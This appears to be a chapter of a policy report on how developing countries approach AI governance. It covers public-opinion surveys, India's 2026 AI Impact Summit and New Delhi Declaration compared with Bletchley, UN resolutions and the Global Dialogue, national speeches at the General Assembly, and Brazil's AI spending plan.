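These preferences suit a broad safety coalition with real obligations better than a small group. However, there is little evidence from developing countries, because only India and China took part. The agreements covered matters such as personal data, jobs and autonomous weapons, and none specifically limited the most capable models.

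### Extinction, pauses and treaties

Very few surveys have asked people in developing countries about catastrophic risk, and fewer still have asked what to do about it. Gallego and colleagues came closest when they asked respondents in six countries to rank seven concerns about AI, including existential risk, described as "catastrophic outcomes". It was the fourth most common top concern across the six countries, behind autonomous weapons, job losses and misinformation. Indian and Chinese respondents could therefore rank it as a concern, but they were not asked to choose between a treaty on catastrophic risk and, say, faster access to AI.

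More recently, the British research firm Public First polled over 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* (June 2026) lists loss of human control over advanced AI among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse. Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. But GZERO Media reports the fears only for all 15 countries combined, so they could be much stronger in Canada than in Nigeria.

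The same problem affects the Carleton-CIGI-Ipsos survey's one result on very advanced AI. The survey found that 52% of respondents trusted AI in general, but only 40% trusted "artificial super intelligence", which it defined as AI that can surpass humans at nearly all tasks. Hampson and colleagues break down the first figure by region but not the second. People who trust the AI on their phones may well be warier of such systems, and it would be useful to know whether this is true of Kenyans.

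Most people who have been asked about strict AI policies live in rich countries. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the British government commissioned before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, covered nine countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and found widespread support for safety testing. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between policies for advanced AI, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. Giving voters in Brazil or Kenya the same choices would test the causal claim much better than asking them another question about excitement.

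Gallup designed its 2026 World Poll to ask people in more than 140 countries about AI, including people who don't use it, so it should cover many countries that the other surveys missed. But questions about attitudes to AI can't show whether people in, say, Bangladesh would support a treaty that limits frontier models if it also delayed their country's access to them.

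## What did India put into the AI Impact Summit?

In February 2026 India became the first developing country to host one of the international AI summits on its own. As host, the Indian government could choose the theme and decide what the working groups would discuss, and it had more influence over the declaration than most other countries. The summit therefore shows what a government with a comparatively optimistic public did when it set the agenda, although public optimism was only one possible reason for its choices.

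### From safety to impact

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, said in a December 2025 interview that the summit had "Impact" in its name because Prime Minister Narendra Modi had repeatedly told officials to approach AI with a positive outlook and without fear (CSIS, *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, 2025). He added that India had tried to shift attention from safety to what AI could do for human development.

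Krishnan was answering his interviewer, Gregory Allen, who had cited Pew's finding that far fewer Indians than Americans were mainly concerned about AI, and asked why Indians were optimistic. (Even fewer Indians were mainly excited than mainly concerned.) Krishnan gave two reasons. AI threatens white-collar work, which makes up a smaller share of jobs in India than in rich countries. Indians also see a chance to "leapfrog", or skip stages of development, as many poor countries did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landline networks. He attributed this view to policymakers, opinion makers and academics, and then to students.

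At least one senior official connected the summit's theme with a hopeful national mood. But he attributed the name to the prime minister's outlook and didn't claim that the government was following public opinion.

The organisers grouped the summit's aims under three "Sutras", or guiding principles: People, Planet and Progress. Seven working groups, called "Chakras", did the detailed work. The Indian government's press office describes them in Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026):

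- Human Capital: skills and changes in work
- Inclusion for Social Empowerment: AI that serves diverse communities
- Safe and Trusted AI: transparency, accountability and shared safeguards
- Science: AI in research, and wider participation in it
- Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency: energy use, resources and climate
- Democratizing AI Resources: fairer access to what countries need to build AI
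- AI for Economic Development and Social Good: productivity and public benefits

Only one of the seven groups was mainly about safety, and none was specifically about frontier AI. Krishnan said about 14 countries were co-chairing the groups with India, and he credited France, the European Union, Britain and Japan with active support.

### What governments endorsed

The summit's main diplomatic result was the New Delhi Declaration, a short text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a section for each Chakra. Its endorsers agree that countries need digital infrastructure and affordable internet before they can make full use of AI. They recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain, so that all countries can develop, adopt and deploy AI. On skills, they want more AI education, retraining for workers, training for public officials and greater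 public awareness of what AI can do. The Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and contains no budget, target or deadline for any of these aims.

The section on trusted AI is equally general. In it, governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation while promoting the public interest. The words "safety", "risk", "harm" and "frontier" do not appear in the Declaration, and it makes no reference to weapons misuse or loss of human control.

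More surprisingly, the Declaration also omits the words "Global South", "developing countries" and "inclusion", although Modi had told the summit that AI must become a medium of inclusion, especially across the Global South. The consultancy DGA Group thinks external pressure softened parts of the text (*AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape*, 2026). Two section titles fit this account. The subject of the "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" group became "Access for Social Empowerment", and "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI". If outside pressure was the cause, it weakened the Declaration's language on inclusion as well as on safety.

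### The voluntary initiatives

The Declaration refers to several separate initiatives, of which the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is the most directly concerned with access. It is a framework for promoting access to basic AI resources, supporting innovation that suits local needs and strengthening countries' AI sectors. The Charter does not oblige a country with plenty of computing power to share any. In the Declaration, governments only "take note of" the Charter, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without approving it.

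*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter. More than three times as many endorsed the Declaration. Most governments that agreed affordable access was important therefore did not endorse the Charter, which is devoted to it.

The Global AI Impact Commons is an online collection of AI projects already in use. Each entry lists, in a standard format, the project's results, its partners, and the money, technology and staff it required. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. According to the entry, the tool could also work in African countries, where pilots are under way, because its costs are modest and the countries share a history of common law with India. A justice ministry could use such an entry to estimate costs before buying a tool.

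This form of capacity-building supplies know-how but not money or chips. Singh and colleagues warn that the collection will need steady funding and regular checking, and they suggest adding failed projects. That seems important because a ministry that sees only successes will probably overestimate its own chances.

The Trusted AI Commons is closest to the concerns of the earlier summits. It is meant to bring together technical tools, benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and good practices that anyone can adapt. The Safe and Trusted AI group had proposed it as the "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of resources for testing and deploying AI in the Global South, and according to DGA Group, the name changed during negotiations. A regulator that can't afford to develop its own tests could use the ones in the Commons. Whether this would reduce catastrophic risk depends on which tests the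 Commons contains, since the description covers both tests of how well a chatbot understands Swahili and tests of whether it can help to make a biological weapon.

Thirteen AI developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. Neither promise covers dangerous capabilities, unlike the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments that sixteen companies agreed to at the Seoul summit in 2024.

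### Comparison with the Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It created no legal obligations either, but its emphasis was very different.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned |
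| Misuse and loss of control | Both named, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Only "potential security aspects" |
| Developers of powerful AI | A particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing | Voluntary measures led by industry |
| Government policy | Policies based on risk, and public bodies able to assess AI | Policies that enable innovation and promote the public interest |
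| Research network | Research on the safety of frontier AI | Use of AI in scientific research |
| Developing countries | Help to build AI capacity and close the development gap | Not named, but affordable access for "all countries" |
| Skills | No programme for workers or the public | Education, retraining and AI literacy |
| Energy | No mention of AI's own energy use | Energy-efficient AI systems |

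At Bletchley, governments affirmed that a deeper understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". They used a very similar sentence in New Delhi to note that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" "remains important".

Most of the New Delhi text is about affordability, skills and the spread of AI. The Bletchley text, which was mostly about risk, had one paragraph on access, in which its signatories said they wanted to bridge the digital divide and named developing countries as needing help. The New Delhi endorsers did not name developing countries as needing help.

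India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Chile, Indonesia, the Philippines and Rwanda were among the 28 countries at Bletchley. So their governments were willing to accept language about catastrophic risk at a British summit, but this doesn't show that they would have given it the same prominence in a text of their own.

### The host, the governments or the times?

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so a different group of countries can't explain the contrast. But some countries had changed leaders, most importantly the United States, where Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden.

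Krishnan's remarks show that India wanted a new emphasis. But in July 2024, when Modi was already prime minister, India hosted a meeting in New Delhi of ministers from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group. In their declaration, the ministers acknowledged emerging risks from advanced AI, including risks to safety and possible malicious use (GPAI, 2024).

Other governments were also moving away from safety as a theme. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul declaration, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. More than half of the decline happened before India's summit, though India had co-hosted Paris. The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), still described the goal as "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and it also stressed the urgent need to help developing countries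 build capacity. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a 2026 position paper on testing AI, describes these changes and the new summit names as moving in the same direction for independent reasons.

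The search for signatures probably played a part as well. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, held back the Declaration for a day, telling reporters, "We are just trying to maximise the number" (eNCA, *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*, 2026). By 31 May 2026 the foreign ministry's list had 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries included Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel.

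The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris statement, joined this time. The text had no binding rules and did not mention safety, which made it easy for the United States to support. Davison (2026), in *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, quotes the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios as arguing that a focus on safety "inhibits a competitive ecosystem". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal global governance of AI.

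India chose to put development first, and it met less resistance than it would have in 2023. But its plans had included a working group with "Safe" in its name and an AI Safety Commons, so the negotiations, more than India's original design, seem to explain why the word "safety" disappeared completely. India doesn't seem to have fought hard to keep it.

The list of endorsers is also a very poor guide to public opinion. All 27 members of the European Union endorsed the Declaration, including several countries whose citizens are wary of AI. Only 12 of the African Union's 55 members did, and they did not include Nigeria or South Africa, where people in online surveys are hopeful about AI. Some countries may have agreed with the Declaration but not endorsed it because their small foreign ministries had other priorities. Governments that did endorse it could still be concerned about frontier AI.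 Finland, Norway and Kenya all endorsed it, and seven months later their leaders signed the appeal for stronger control of frontier models.

### India's reasons at home

Modi cited public enthusiasm for AI in his opening speech (PMINDIA, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He said, "India does not see fear in AI. India sees fortune in AI." He welcomed delegates on behalf of 1.4 billion Indians "eager to embrace innovation", and praised the speed and trust with which young people were taking up AI.

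Modi presented this enthusiasm as an advantage for the country rather than a mandate from voters. He ended the speech with an invitation to develop AI in India and sell it to the world, and a large population of willing users makes that invitation more attractive. He also pointed to the young people who had filled the summit's exhibition, though Davison reports that many visitors had come hoping to find work or funding for nonprofit projects.

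Investment was a clearer motive. According to Singh and colleagues, India has nearly 20% of the world's data but only about 3% of its data-centre capacity. Shortly before the summit, the government's annual budget introduced a long tax holiday for cloud companies that use data centres in India. According to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Vaishnaw said after the summit that he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The two largest pledges came from the Indian conglomerates Reliance ($110 billion over seven years) and Adani ($100 billion by 2035). If Vaishnaw's total includes them, much of the money will arrive later than he suggested. In the week of the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure supplies of computer chips.

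India also wanted to raise its international standing. Modi called the summit a source of pride for the whole Global South, and the Press Information Bureau described India as seeking to shape global AI norms and act as a convenor. This aim gave India a reason to seek many endorsers, even if that meant vaguer wording. Support for the declaration from the United States, China and Russia helped show that a developing country could lead talks on a major technology.

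Officials also spoke of economic development with some urgency. In a September 2025 speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, Krishnan called AI "probably the last opportunity" for countries of the Global South to truly grow. In the CSIS interview, he gave the example of AI tools that could help doctors diagnose more patients where there are too few doctors. A government that believes this has a strong reason to ask for access to AI, because delay would mean worse health and lower incomes.

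The Declaration's preference for voluntary measures also matched India's domestic policy. The guidelines India released in November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary compliance by companies. Krishnan said the government would regulate further if necessary but did not want to rush, and described his ministry primarily as a promoter of the industry.

Public opinion fits the timing of India's change less well. In the Ipsos surveys, urban Indians were somewhat more nervous about AI in 2025 than in 2023, while their government moved in the opposite direction, away from the language it had accepted at Bletchley.

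### Was safety sidelined?

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that delegates in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control over AI more urgently than ever, but that these risks had not reached the official outcome. He was right about the Declaration. His complaint is less convincing on child safety if the outcome includes the summit's supporting papers, because IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists one called *AI and Child Safety*.

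Other critics put more of the blame on companies. Before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) argued in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the original vision of a safety summit had become diluted as host countries and the AI industry each pursued their own interests. This criticism applies to Britain, South Korea and France as much as to India. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders' Declaration Means* objects that the company commitments served to spread AI widely, with little regard for harm to people or the environment.

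Supporters can reply that the summit paid more attention to safety than its declaration did. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026) describes a session on how developing countries could act together on the safety of frontier AI. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, the British AI minister wrote that the summit would showcase the report. At the leaders' meeting, Modi called for transparent "glass box" safety rules, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AI Is A Shared Resource For Humanity, Must Be Ethical'* (2026). India was also setting up its own AI safety institute.

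Some supporters reject the idea that safety should come first. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, argues in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that earlier meetings had marginalised the priorities of many developing countries and that India's summit put those priorities at the centre. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Davison that more countries in the Global South were starting by asking how to build AI that is safe, inclusive and useful for development. On this view, a medical chatbot that gives bad advice in Hindi is a safety problem, and fixing it serves both safety and development.

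This is a good reply to the charge that India cared only about growth, but it doesn't address Brakel's point about loss of control. Better testing in Hindi would make AI safer for many people, but it wouldn't show whether a frontier model could evade human oversight. Governments discussed that danger in New Delhi but left it out of the text they endorsed.

Access and safety can also conflict, most clearly over open-source AI. Modi argued in his speech that when developers share their systems' code, "millions of young minds can make them safer and better". Openness helps outsiders find faults and lets poorer countries adapt models cheaply. But once a developer has released a highly capable model for anyone to download, malicious users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. The New Delhi endorsers supported open-source applications "where appropriate", without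 saying when a model would be too dangerous to release openly.

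## What have developing countries asked for at the United Nations?

Few developing countries will host a summit as India did, but they can make demands together at the UN General Assembly. Members of the G77 hold more than two-thirds of the seats, which is enough to pass any resolution. Winning a vote on a non-binding text would not get them much, though, because most of the computing power, money and expertise they want belongs to governments and companies that the Assembly can't force to share them. They therefore have good reason to seek texts that richer countries will also accept.

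Between March 2024 and August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted three main resolutions on civilian AI. All three exclude military uses, such as autonomous weapons on a battlefield, but not the danger that a criminal could use a civilian model to make a pathogen.

### The American resolution

The United States led the first of these resolutions, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or resolution 78/265. The draft named 55 sponsors, including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa but not India, Nigeria or China. Other governments could still join them. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March 2024. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the American representative said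 her government had engaged with over 120 countries to write it.

A resolution's preamble gives background, and its numbered "operative" paragraphs contain the Assembly's decisions and requests. In the first operative paragraph of 78/265, the Assembly resolved to bridge the AI divide between and within countries. It then asked governments to help developing countries with digital infrastructure, affordable technology, technical expertise, data and computing power. It wanted them to provide finance urgently and to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase meaning that no company has to hand over technology unless it agrees to.

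This resolution gives more space to risk than the two that followed. The preamble lists harms that badly designed or malicious AI could cause, including discrimination, loss of privacy, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". In the operative part, the Assembly encouraged governments to promote testing for risks before deployment, channels for users and outsiders to report incidents, and investment in security. These measures would be useful for frontier AI, but they apply to AI systems in general and set no stricter standard for the most capable ones. The Assembly used its firmest language on human rights, calling on states to stop using AI systems that can't operate in line with human rights law.

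The Assembly also stressed that standards for safe AI should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and fair access to its benefits. The United States had led this text and many European governments had sponsored it, so a focus on access at the UN doesn't prove a distinctively Southern outlook. The United States wanted agreement from the whole Assembly, and putting the divide first was probably one way to get it.

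### The Chinese resolution

On 1 July 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution that China had proposed, again without a vote. Resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is almost entirely about what developing countries lack. China's representative argued that these countries were not getting the full benefits of AI, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024).

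The operative paragraphs begin with the same promise to bridge the AI divide. The Assembly encouraged governments to include AI in their national development plans, and richer countries to offer more finance, technical assistance, training courses and joint research laboratories. It asked the Secretary-General to report on the particular problems that developing countries face in building AI capacity. It also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which clearly appeals to China because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to it.

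Risk is a much smaller part of the July resolution than of the March one. In March the Assembly recognised that misused or badly designed AI systems "pose risks", and listed those risks. In July it recognised only that they "could pose potential risks and challenges", and gave no list. The July resolution's operative paragraphs contain a general aim of minimising AI's risks and advice to consider benefits and risks when expanding tools such as open-source AI. They omit the March requests for testing before deployment and for incident reporting.

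Even the sentence about potential risks is weak evidence of concern, because such sentences seem to be routine. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes it as an example of how international texts on AI, from UN resolutions to the Bletchley Declaration, habitually mention opportunities alongside risks. The measures governments ask each other to take against the risks are better evidence, and in this resolution they asked for very little.

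More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, according to *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), a report by China's state news agency in China Daily. Co-sponsorship is better evidence of support than silence, because a government has to add its name. But the text did not oblige sponsors to pay for anything.

### A panel and a forum

The third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025), set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. No country sponsored it. The Assembly's president submitted the draft after talks led by Costa Rica and Spain.

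The Panel has 40 experts, no more than two from any one country, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year it must summarise existing research on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts" in a report that informs policy but doesn't prescribe it. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days where the Panel presents its report to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners.

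The word "risks" appears only once in the text, in that description of the Panel's work. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is the first of seven topics for the Dialogue, ahead of gaps in capacity. But the Assembly said the overall purpose of the discussions is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides.

Developing countries negotiated as a bloc, the Group of 77 (G77), which Kenya represented for eight months. On the day the resolution was adopted, the Group of 77 (2025) said that its flexibility did not mean it would compromise on its core priorities, "first and foremost" capacity-building. It also named three other aims, and the table compares all four with what the resolution provides.

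| What the G77 wanted | What the resolution provides |
|---|---|
| Strong provisions on capacity-building | A topic for the Dialogue, and encouragement for UN agencies to help within their existing resources |
| A real part in nominating experts | An open call, after which the Secretary-General recommends 40 people, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees |
| A clear outcome for the Dialogue | A summary by the co-chairs each year, and talks in the second cycle to agree "common understandings" |
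| Continuity for both bodies | A possible decision on their future during the Assembly session that starts in September 2027 |

The G77 got its top priority onto the agenda but secured no money for it. Even the Panel and the Dialogue depend partly on voluntary contributions. The Assembly requested these to help people from developing countries pay for travel. The bloc's statement, like the resolution, focuses on inclusion, equity and national sovereignty. The statement does not mention weapons misuse or loss of control.

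### What agreement without a vote conceals

The Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote when no state asks for one, so the record doesn't show which governments wanted the text and which only tolerated it. A government may keep quiet because it agrees, because the text places no burden on it, because an objection would annoy its partners, or because its small mission in New York has nobody who follows AI.

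The two largest groups in the negotiations welcomed resolution 79/325 for different reasons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Iraq, speaking for the G77, talked about sovereignty, fair access and capacity, while Denmark, speaking for the European Union, emphasised the Panel's scientific independence and the role of groups outside government.

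The American case shows even more clearly that a country could let resolution 79/325 pass without approving of it. On the August morning when the Assembly adopted the resolution, the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to vote against that text. It could have done the same with the AI resolution. Less than six months later, its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

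She said this on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Associated Press reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (WTOP, 2026) that America's allies voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries.

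This vote is better evidence than a consensus, but the Assembly was voting only on a list of names. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of Russia's nominee, who it said helped to run a large state-owned bank. Another 72 member states recorded no position. Many of the 117 votes came from Europe and other rich countries, so dozens of the G77's members must have been among the 72, even though Uruguay, speaking for the whole group, supported developing countries' inclusion and regretted that there was a vote. Some may have been absent, and others may not have wanted to vote against the United States.

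In speeches around the vote, China's representative urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran's said the Panel must hear the voice of developing countries. Mexico's representative praised the range of countries and disciplines on the list.

### The first Global Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's page on the *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting. Before it began, UN News interviewed them and the Panel's leaders, and Global Issues published the interviews as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026).

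They described two very different worst cases. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said there was no scientific guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, said developing countries were worried about being left behind so quickly that they might never catch up. If he was right, their governments demand access to AI partly out of fear, which they could feel without being optimistic about the technology.

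The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They had observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build "capacity, not access alone".
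- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment, cooperation and access to technology are essential.
- Governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and above all protect children.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

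On the first point, CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* describes a wish to be able to develop, shape and govern AI as well as use it. The four areas include no agreement on catastrophic risk, even though Bengio's Panel presented its report at the same meeting.

These are the co-chairs' conclusions, and no government had to approve them. The treatment of human rights shows how far a summary can differ from what participants said. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, notes that the G77's statement in Geneva did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. A statement by a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either. Uruguay, which had spoken for the G77 in February, referred to international human rights law in its own statement, as did Australia and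 the European Union. A bloc this large tends to drop whatever some members dislike, so its statements can leave out things that many members want.

The scholars found one recurring theme in the statements that might lead to real commitments: universal access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. The statements contained very little about where governments could prevent AI from threatening peace or security.

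The most concrete request was for money. In its statement to the Dialogue, the South Centre (2026) called for a Global Fund on AI to help finance infrastructure in developing countries. Guterres had already proposed a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in these countries (Digital Watch, *Keynote-António Guterres*). The co-chairs' four areas mention "sustained investment" but not a fund. Rich countries have often accepted the need for investment more readily than a mechanism that would require them to pay for it.

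The South Centre also wanted governments to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource. Developing countries would then control how companies collect data about their citizens and receive a fair share of the gains. This goes further than a request for help because it treats developing countries as suppliers of something valuable. It could also make AI more expensive to build.

Costa Rica asked for both capacity and safety in a more technical proposal, which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes as "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on common terms, comparable categories of risk, compatible systems for reporting incidents, and tests that work in many languages. A small country could then use another's safety assessment of a model instead of paying for its own. The proposal would not limit frontier AI, but limits would be hard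 to enforce without some of these tools.

Campaigners from the Global South were angrier than their governments. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) describes AI as continuing "neocolonial structures of development", in which poorer countries supply minerals, energy and cheap labour while American and Chinese companies control more than 90% of data-centre capacity. The campaigners wanted publicly owned computing power for the world, an end to corporate impunity, and greater obligations for the countries most responsible for these problems. Although activists are no more typical of the public than ministers are, those in Geneva who claimed to speak for ordinary citizens of the Global South sounded much less hopeful than the respondents in online surveys.

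### Eight speeches in September 2026

Two months after Geneva, national leaders gave their yearly speeches in the Assembly's General Debate. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate, said 128 speakers raised AI, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The number has risen steeply since 2022, partly because that year's debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any such total also depends on whether passing references count, and a speaker can mention AI without taking a position on it.

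The table sorts eight of these speeches by their main demand, using the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix collected.

| Country | Main demand | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Access | Technology transfer, skills and affordable technology |
| DR Congo | Access | A fund for capacity-building, and recognition of the part that its cobalt plays in AI infrastructure |
| Nigeria | Access | AI for health care, education, farming, government and productivity |
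| Barbados | A seat at the table | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape |
| South Africa | A seat at the table | An African stake in making the rules, and more processing of minerals in Africa |
| India | National control | Each country's right to its own models and strategies |
| Türkiye | A binding convention | A UN treaty on AI, which President Erdoğan called "long overdue" |
| Argentina | Less regulation | No pre-emptive rules, limited liability for companies that operate AI agents, and tax incentives |

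(Türkiye is an awkward case, because it belongs to the OECD and is not in the G77.)

Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had the most similar positions. Bangladesh's prime minister said, "We do not want today's digital divide to become tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide," and his Congolese counterpart said nearly the same thing. Nigeria's position was only loosely similar. Its vice-president acknowledged that AI could help countries "to wage war", then listed other things it could do. In a remark about paranoia, he rejected a fearful attitude to AI without requesting anything specific.

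The demand for a seat at the table is a demand to help write the rules for AI, which could be strict or loose. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that AI will affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Having a say in the rules is different from having access to the technology. A country could get cheap models from a foreign company on the company's own terms, with no say in the rules, or its diplomats could help write rules for systems that its citizens couldn't afford. The Congolese government wanted both a say and access. At a Security Council briefing the same week, its foreign minister objected to developing countries being "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere".

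The Congolese and South African governments used their speeches to ask for a better price for their critical minerals as well as for assistance. Both linked AI to these minerals, which the industry needs for its hardware. South Africa's foreign minister wanted more of the processing done in Africa, where it would create jobs and earn more than exporting raw ore.

Other demands conflict. A convention would bind the states that ratified it, whereas Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued that government control over innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop and deploy its own models according to its own goals. An international limit on training very capable models would restrict that right. Unlike Barbados, India has an industry that might want to build such models one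 day. Jaishankar also said that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South, so India expects to supply AI to other developing countries as well as buy it from American companies.

In these passages, none of the eight asked for limits on frontier AI, although Türkiye's convention could include them. But one speech can't cover everything a government wants. South Africa's foreign minister, for example, spoke about Africa's stake in the rules three days after his president signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier models.

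The speakers' reasons for their demands included inequality between countries, minerals, sovereignty and economic freedom. In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix collected, none of them cited their citizens' enthusiasm for AI, although Modi had done so in New Delhi. The speeches alone therefore provide no direct evidence that this enthusiasm influenced the demands, but it could have, because a leader addressing other governments has little reason to mention opinion at home.

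The disagreements will matter more at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must consult governments to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for AI governance. Governments will find it easiest to agree on closing the AI divide, since the General Assembly has already promised to do so in resolutions led by the United States and by China. It will be harder to agree on whether the rules should be binding and who would write them, even among developing countries.

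## How do Brazil and African governments present AI?

Governments can present AI differently to their own companies, voters and parliaments than to other governments. In international talks, Brazil has asked for access to AI and control over its own technology. At home, its Congress has spent more than three years on a bill that would ban some uses of AI and closely regulate others. Most African governments with an AI policy have a strategy rather than a law, and they present AI mainly as a means of development.

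### Brazil's spending plan and the BRICS statement

The Brazilian AI Plan of July 2024 is mostly about building up the country's own industry. The government set out to spend about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) between 2024 and 2028, divided as follows:

| Purpose | Billion reais | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI in business | 13.79 | 60% |
| Computing infrastructure and AI development | 5.79 | 25% |
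| Public services | 1.76 | 8% |
| Training | 1.15 | 5% |
| Projects with immediate impact | 0.44 | 2% |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 | under 0.5% |

Drafting rules costs far less than buying computers, so the last row doesn't show that the government cared little about regulation. The projects better show what it meant by sovereignty. They included a supercomputer intended to rank among the world's five most powerful and language models trained in Portuguese on Brazilian data, both of which would make Brazil less dependent on foreign companies.

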